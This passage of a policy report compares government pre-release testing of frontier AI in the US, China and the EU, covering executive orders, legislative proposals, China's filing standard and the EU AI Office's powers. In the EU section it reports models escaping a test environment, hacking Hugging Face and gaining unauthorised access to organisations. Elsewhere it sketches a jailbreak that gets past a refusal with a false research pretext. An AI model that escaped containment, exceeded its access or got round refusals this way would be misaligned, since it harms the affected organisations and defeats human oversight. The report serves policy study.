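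Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version. That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a classified process for measuring models' ability in cyber attack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The order does not name CAISI, and CAISI's parent, NIST, is only one of the bodies to be consulted.

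That arrangement is entirely voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Its formal test covers only cyber capabilities, so biological and chemical risks, which CAISI covers, do not count toward the threshold.

Ten days later, the government made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic presumably could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough to keep the service open. The models came back on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

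Before that, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that pressure from the administration had led it to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such vetting should not become "the long-term default", but that going along with it was the best way to get the models to more people.

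### Voluntary testing or licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission before it may sell a product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order created such a system, and notes that its author predicted this when Trump signed it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the left, calling the framework "voluntary" in name only.

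The argument rests on the two interventions together. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request it received, but the request came two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's best products, and few companies would risk the same treatment by refusing.

The administration says it opposes regulation of this kind and has not introduced it. The text of the order supports this claim, since it sets no penalty for staying out. The government can also argue that export controls are an older, separate power, which it used against particular models because of a specific security fear. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

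The legal basis for the Anthropic action is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines the theory of "deemed exports", under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as exporting it. But a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce bureau in charge has said that potential access to controlled technology is not a release. Commerce might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the relevant entry. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. Even if that is right, it may not help a developer much, because Anthropic's models were back after 19 days and a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer.

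On balance the critics are right about how the system works, but "licensing" is too generous a term, because an ordinary licence comes with published conditions and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner was still asking which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments, a question Britain's testers had just run into. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suspects that the government acted less from fear of the model than because of its long quarrel with Anthropic over military use. Outsiders cannot confirm or rule out that suspicion without seeing the test results and the criteria.

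### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Three of the main proposals would replace this improvisation with a law, and they differ most over who can stop a release. One is OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, which Khan (2026) reviews clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

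Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger regime, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block a deployment that failed its tests or reverse one that had already happened. The difference matters most for catastrophic risks such as a biological attack, because disclosure and later liability cannot undo the harm. Khan considers both workable for most purposes.

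*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that Americans for Responsible Innovation put forward in August, would have government staff carry out the examinations. It would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The computing threshold is the weaker of the two because developers keep learning to get the same performance from less computing, and the group wants the regulator to review it regularly.

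Some government staff would test models. Others would continuously examine each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve's standing teams do at the largest banks. Tests can reveal that a model has passed a danger threshold without the developer reacting, while examiners with access to the company's internal processes can discover that it never ran the tests it promised. The examiners would also check whether a developer's published safety framework meets a federal minimum, a judgement that would always stay with the government. They would check whether the developer follows that framework too, but private auditors could take on part of this work once officials had certified that enough competent auditors existed.

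Senior officials could also halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend the June action before a judge within three days.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay calls for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Permanent evaluators suit this last rule because it applies before there is a release to inspect. They would require more staff, however, since an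 examiner based at one company cannot help with the queue at another, and they may in time adopt the company's view.

Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. The suspicion is that large developers want rules that they can afford and newcomers cannot. OpenAI's blueprint gives this suspicion some support. Khan points out that audits and compulsory tests work like a tollbooth for a start-up trying to reach the frontier, and that the blueprint does not specify where the threshold lies or who pays. CAISI would also develop its methods with the developers and rely partly on their measurements, so the companies would help decide what counts as dangerous.

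Khan still sees a role for industry, since much of the expertise is there. As a remedy, she suggests that CAISI publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say itself. She would also add recusal rules and cooling-off periods for staff hired from the laboratories. The capture objection is weaker against Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, which exempts companies below its spending threshold and lets the regulator set standards above industry practice. Large companies can also gain influence when there is no law, because unpublished case-by-case decisions favour whoever has the best contacts in Washington.

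The James Madison Institute objects for the opposite reason. It fears that a White House that vets models before release could extract concessions from their makers, including over the models' output. A statute with published criteria and quick access to a court would reduce that danger but not remove it, because a president could still choose who runs the testing agency.

### When the evaluator runs out of time

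Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to finish each evaluation by a deadline set in law. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan thinks this makes a compulsory test close to advisory. The rule would be effective only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out, so it would be least effective when CAISI was busiest.

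A simple queue with illustrative numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted about five models a year, one would arrive every two weeks. Suppose a proper test occupies one team for six weeks, teams take models in order and finish every test they start, and the legal deadline is eight weeks after submission.

| Model | Submitted | Deadline | Test ends, two teams | Test ends, three teams |
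|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 0 | Week 8 | Week 6 | Week 6 |
| 2 | Week 2 | Week 10 | Week 8 | Week 8 |
| 3 | Week 4 | Week 12 | Week 12 | Week 10 |
| 4 | Week 6 | Week 14 | Week 14 | Week 12 |
| 5 | Week 8 | Week 16 | Week 18 (late) | Week 14 |
| 6 | Week 10 | Week 18 | Week 20 (late) | Week 16 |
| 7 | Week 12 | Week 20 | Week 24 (late) | Week 18 |
| 8 | Week 14 | Week 22 | Week 26 (late) | Week 20 |
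| 9 | Week 16 | Week 24 | Week 30 (late) | Week 22 |

Two teams finish testing a model every three weeks on average, while a new one arrives every two. They meet the first four deadlines, two of them only just, and miss all the rest. By the ninth model, the developer may release in the same week the test begins. Three teams would meet every deadline. The law is the same with two teams or three, so whether it has any effect on the fifth model depends on whether the budget covers the third team.

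Khan suggests funding the evaluator to match its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In this example, four extra weeks would be enough to finish testing models five to eight on time, but the ninth would still be late. An extension can absorb a busy month but not a permanent shortage of testing capacity. A stricter law could forbid release until the test was complete, however long it took. Developers would then bear the delays, which would give them a reason to lobby for a better-funded evaluator or for easier tests.

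OpenAI's blueprint includes two provisions that would shorten the queue for evaluation at the start. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and minor new versions of a model would not need a fresh evaluation. Neither provision obliges Congress to increase CAISI's budget as the number of models grows, and CAISI's appropriation has hardly changed while its work has grown.

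More funding would not immediately give CAISI more capacity, either. Khan thinks computing is a smaller constraint than finding specialists and secure facilities for classified work. CAISI has to compete for specialists with the companies it tests, which pay more. Faster hiring procedures would help, but they would not close the pay gap.

An evaluator under pressure could also meet every deadline without more staff by testing less. If the two teams in the example cut each test from six weeks to four, they would keep up with the arrivals indefinitely. Britain's institute has warned that tests on a small budget can make a model look safer than it is. Congress would notice a missed deadline but might well not notice a shorter test, so a law that sets a deadline for evaluations would also need to set the minimum they must cover.

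## China: a government test that chatbots must pass before release

China has had a compulsory test since August 2023, when the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or an image generator must assess its safety, file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and satisfy officials who try the product themselves. Unlike the British and American testing bodies, the CAC has the legal power to keep a product off the market. It also runs much of China's political censorship, and the test is part of that work.

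### Who files and who tests

The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means almost any generative AI product that the public can use. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. But Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, reports that some industry insiders suggested officials had applied the filing duty even to products meant only for businesses.

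If a business only connects its app to a model someone else has already filed, it registers with the local internet office instead of going through the national procedure. It must display the model's name and filing number.

Other applicants usually begin with an ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and then go through a harder procedure. The developer submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also sets up test accounts so that the provincial office can question the model before release. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies. Accounts differed on whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the documents to the national office.

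Officials can demand a test account, and during an inspection the provider must also explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work. On paper, this goes well beyond black-box access.

The CAC does not publish the questions its own testers ask. The lawyers all expected political and other content controls to be central. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces an account that an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou gave to the Financial Times. The employee said a special CAC team carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed the first time for a reason that "wasn't very clear", so its staff asked other companies what to change. It passed the second time, after a process that took months.

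Officials do not formally fail a model. If they are not satisfied, the developer adjusts it and tries again, and some developers may repeat this process for a long time. Scholars therefore disagree about what to call the system. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as registration. Matt Sheehan compares it to licensing, because officials withhold their acceptance until they are satisfied, and the Hangzhou account supports his view.

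The CAC may take down a service that has not filed, and app stores must check compliance before listing a service, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Where no other law sets a penalty, the Interim Measures allow regulators to warn the provider and order it to correct the fault, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

### The published standard

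Developers base their own assessment on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), as the standard is titled, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It kept the pass marks of an earlier technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024). Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which are among the companies that take the test, helped draft the new version, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

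The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender or health. Five are commercial, including copyright infringement and disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful content, mainly in sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

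Developers must write their own banks of test questions and update them at least once a month. They then draw random samples and check the answers.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
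| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main text of the standard sets the 90% mark. An appendix of reference methods sets the sample sizes and the two marks for refusals. Under these methods, a model has to meet all of them to comply.

The limit on wrongful refusals stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. The bank of questions that a chatbot should answer covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. The 5% limit applies only to this bank, although the Financial Times described it as 5% of all questions. The developer puts questions that the chatbot should refuse in a separate bank, and the chatbot must refuse nearly all of them.

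The rules also cover training data. A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable, and software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be acceptable.

Developers may hire a third-party auditor for all this, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise article on a 2024 draft of the standard, found that practically none did. It also cites an anonymous technology worker who argues that companies can use forbidden training data and hide it from regulators. Officials may compensate by being stricter elsewhere. NetEase, a technology company, reports that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard does, and it advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. But NetEase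 sells compliance services, so it benefits if developers believe the test is hard.

### How often a model below the mark would pass

A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time, two percentage points below the pass mark, would average 880 acceptable answers in a check of 1,000 questions. It needs at least 900 to pass. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the count usually strays from its average, is √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10.3, so the model has to score nearly two standard deviations above its average. Adding up the binomial probabilities of every score from 900 to 1,000 gives a 2.7% chance of passing.

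| Share of answers that are truly acceptable | Chance of passing one check of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 2.7% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

A sample of 1,000 questions quite reliably separates an 88% model from a 92% one. Chance matters more near the 90% pass mark, and a model with a true rate of 91% would still fail about one time in eight. The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse, two points below the 95% pass mark, would pass about one time in ten.

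This calculation treats each question as an independent draw from a very large pool. If 88% is instead the model's exact score on a bank of 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 covers half the bank, and the chance of passing falls to about 0.4%. The model must also pass the software check, which lowers its chances further. But the standard sets no limit on attempts. With ten fresh samples from a large pool, the 88% model would have about a 24% chance of passing the first check at least once.

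The choice of questions is a bigger weakness than sampling error. A developer can raise its score by writing easier questions, although officials see the question bank. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others, for a total of 1,130, and the developer chooses the topics of the remaining 870. A single overall mark can also hide a serious fault. If only 20 questions in the bank concern privacy, about ten will appear in a sample of 1,000, and a model could get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point.

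### More than a thousand approvals

The number of approved services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest count, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filed services and 955 locally registered applications as of 31 October 2026.

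Approvals have accelerated this year. There were 48 new filings in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October, more than two a day. Britain's institute, by comparison, has tested a little over 30 models since it opened. China can approve so many because developers do much of the testing themselves, provincial offices share the work, and asking a chatbot questions is much cheaper than testing whether it can break into a network.

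The wait is still long for an industry that releases new models every few weeks. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* puts the wait at two to five months for developed models. In February 2026, officials in Beijing said they had cut the average to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then the city had approved 216 models, more than a quarter of the national total. When a developer makes an important update, the standard requires it only to repeat its own assessment. This saves time but leaves officials relying on the developer's word unless they inspect again.

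The CAC publishes only approvals, so the public cannot calculate a pass rate. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of them approved. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted to release them to the public.

The system has also spread to new kinds of product in 2026. In April the CAC and four other departments issued separate rules for services that imitate human companions (summarised in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments*, 2026). Chambers reports that companion services with a million registered users now need a security assessment. The September and October approvals included one companion service and three services that run on phones. Under the standard, a model that runs on a device must check its output against a keyword list and keep safety logs, which it can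 upload or the user can export.

Foreign companies also file. Apple has completed the procedure to offer Apple Intelligence on tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Apple chose to comply in China, a much larger market than Britain or Australia, which a developer might skip to avoid a test.

### Little on dangerous capabilities

The 2024 technical document told developers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the risk that someone would use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for any of these. The 2025 standard dropped the passage.

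Some of the 31 risks overlap with these dangers. For instance, a developer could count bomb-making instructions as promoting terrorism or endangering health. But the test measures only whether a model's answers are acceptable, and a model that refuses to answer may still have the dangerous knowledge. The standard also does not require adversarial testing (red teaming). Bit Wise gives a hypothetical example of a chatbot that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then describes them when the user claims to be researching foreign misinformation. The same trick might get around a refusal to help with a weapon. The British institute's testers try such tricks, and they found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.

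The scheme does not cover models that a company uses only internally, so it would not catch a dangerous system that the developer had no plans to release.

Bit Wise suggests that the same procedure could become a powerful way to control frontier risks, since officials already see products before release and can block them. This is legally plausible, but the staffing would have to change. If every filing needed one team for six weeks, as in the American example above, the 133 filings in September and October would have required about 90 teams. The CAC would have to reserve thorough testing for the few most capable models. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was already considering a lighter procedure for most models because it was struggling with the number of filings.

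### A workable test with bad criteria

China has shown that a state can require a pre-release test and apply it to more than a thousand services, but this is not a reason to support what the test checks for.

The political criteria do harm because they reward failures of accuracy. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three leading Chinese chatbots, none of which would give any information about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention in 2017. The Financial Times found that most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Vague criteria make the harm worse, because a developer that does not know what counts as harming the national image has good reason to block more than it needs to.

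Defenders can point out that much of the list would be uncontroversial in most countries. The standard protects privacy, forbids many kinds of discrimination and requires developers to let users opt out of training on their conversations, within four clicks if the option is in a menu. The Interim Measures also provide for "tolerant and cautious" management, and the head of the CAC said in August 2024 that the agency would reduce companies' compliance costs.

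The number of approved services has grown more than sixfold since August 2024, so the test has not stopped companies from launching products. Some critics had expected the rules to cripple the industry. Language Log, for example, predicted in July 2024 that China's AI efforts would end in "abject failure". The count of approved services does not cover products that companies abandoned or subjects they trained their models to avoid.

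Another government could keep the useful parts, such as access before release and published pass marks, and replace the political criteria. It would also need to change how officials reach their decisions. The CAC's own questions are secret, it does not always explain a rejection, and it publishes no list of the services it has rejected. An office with that much discretion could use even a test for cyber weapons to put political pressure on a developer, as the James Madison Institute fears the White House would. Publishing the official criteria, giving written reasons and allowing appeals to a court would make that harder.

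## The European Union's AI Office: power to demand access

The AI Office can legally demand far more access than the British or American testing bodies, including access to a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose models. Unlike the Chinese regulator, it does not approve models before release, but the Commission may investigate them afterwards.

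The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American plan for government examiners.

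### From a request for documents to a fine

| Article | What can trigger it | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | It needs information to check compliance, or the scientific panel needs it | Request documents and answers |
| 92 | The answers are not enough, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model or appoint experts to do so |
| 93 | A developer is not complying, or an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
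| 101 | A developer breaks the rules, misleads the Commission, refuses access or ignores a required measure | Fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the office doubts a developer's claim that its model would not help anyone make a biological weapon, it would normally begin by asking for the test results. It can do this without suspecting a breach. If the developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. False, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

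If the answers don't settle the question, the office can test the model itself after consulting a board of the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these evaluations, allows the Commission to request access through a programming interface, the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It must specify in advance what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the work.

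The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of what the testers do. This helps keep the test meaningful, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them. But the logs might also reveal someone misusing the access to copy the weights. The rules let the Commission have them switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

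The Commission can have outside experts do the testing. It can choose them from a list drawn up after an open call, appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or buy the service through public procurement. In judging whether an expert is independent, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources with a developer, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically rule them out. A ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection proves right.

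If the tests in the example show that the model gives real help with a weapon, the Commission could require better safeguards or, if necessary, take the model off the European market. It would usually hold a "structured dialogue" first. If the developer offers its own remedy, the Commission can make that offer binding, which is quicker than fighting over an order.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The rules set no expiry date for such an order, unlike the 72-hour halts that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed, so a developer that objected would have to go to court itself.

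For a company with annual turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover rather than €15 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Imposing a fine takes longer because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can also see the evidence, though only named outside lawyers and experts may read documents that contain other companies' secrets. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new step in its investigation restarts that five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. These time limits suit a small staff, but the developer may have replaced the model several times before the Commission imposes a fine.

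### One power used so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only Article 91. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests, each headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties.

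Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A separate set of questions, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

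The requests followed accidents that summer. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission was already in regular contact with both developers, but at first would not say whether it had sent them formal requests. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it had. The documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

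The Act may not apply to these accidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests, and called it a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. A Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

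The Commission's reading makes more practical sense, because otherwise a model could damage European companies for months while still legally counting as a laboratory experiment. Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of a product launch, and a court might well prefer it. Neither reading would let the office act on a dangerous model that is still inside the laboratory. But many of the Commission's questions do not depend on the dispute, because a developer that already sells a systemic-risk model in Europe has to protect it and monitor its use whatever happens in its tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission's security questions also cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

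On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". As of 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. ENISA is not the EU body that can compel access to models. Nobody has announced an evaluation under Article 92, and the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

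A fine would also have political consequences. When the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Before August, researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission in a letter to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

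### The scientific panel

The scientific panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission invited applications in June 2025, seeking people who could advise on systemic risks, which models pose them and how to evaluate them, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It appointed the members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), they have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society.

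The panel must include at least one expert from each EU country and each of a few close neighbours such as Norway, and no more than three from any country. At least 80% of its members must come from these countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. That leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for experts from elsewhere, including the United States and Britain, where much of the experience with frontier models is. The quotas make the panel more acceptable to the member states, but it might be technically stronger without them.

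The Act requires panel members to be independent of every AI developer. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must publish a declaration of their interests. The AI Office must run a system to prevent conflicts of interest. National governments may have to pay a fee when they ask the panel for help.

The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". It can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should come under the stricter rules. The alert must give reasons. The Commission can then open an investigation, including an evaluation under Article 92, but does not have to. The panel has no legal power to demand information from a developer, but it can ask the Commission to request what it needs.

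In October the experts told Virkkunen that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices. They suspected that many incidents went unreported, and said that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Staff and money

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other counts of the safety team are similar. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36, and the New York Times counted about 40 people in the safety unit in September. Even if all of them were technical specialists, the unit would have well under half as many specialists as Britain's institute, which has no enforcement duties.

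The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. It has been advertising contract positions in the two teams, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked for a staff of 160 by 2030. That would be more than four times the 36 they use as a baseline.

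Funding for these posts competes with all other spending in the EU budget, because the Act includes no levy on AI developers like the one that large online platforms pay for their supervision. The Commission also has less freedom to recruit than the British institute. Its posts are normally open only to EU citizens, and temporary contracts do little to attract people whom American laboratories also want to hire. The New York Times investigation that Uuk summarises found that shortages of staff and money had hindered enforcement and that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

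The office has recruited Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, and he will support its model testing. It can also commission evaluations from outside experts, so it would not need to hire a specialist for every risk, though it would still need staff to specify and check the work.

Touzet advises the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible and fits the office's size. A team of 38 could examine a handful of developers closely or send letters to dozens, but it probably could not do both well. However, a smaller developer, perhaps one with weaker security, might then go years without a serious check. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to such a company at little cost.

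### National authorities

The AI Office enforces the Act for general-purpose models, for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, such as a hospital diagnostic tool from an independent supplier.

The Act requires each country to give its authorities enough money, equipment and staff. The authorities need enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and computing, expertise in data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety, and knowledge of the relevant standards and laws. Every two years, governments must report to the Commission on whether these resources are adequate.

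By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A government that has not named an authority is unlikely to have staffed it. The EU has since postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay gives governments time to hire but removes the pressure to do so soon.

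### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must demonstrate compliance another way.

Under the safety chapter, developers of systemic-risk models should run their own tests and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with enough access, information and time to do the job. After release, developers should also let a number of outsiders study the model free of charge, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. Studying that version helps reveal abilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide.

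A developer can skip the outside evaluation before release if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for an evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since retesting every small update would waste scarce specialists' time. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether either exception applies. It also chooses the evaluator, whereas the Commission does so under Article 92.

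The AI Office is still working out who counts as qualified. On 27 November it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether a regulator should grade evaluators, and whether evaluators should get access to models that exist only inside the company, training data and incident records, and perhaps advance notice of new training methods. It also asks on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators should rotate and observe a cooling-off period.

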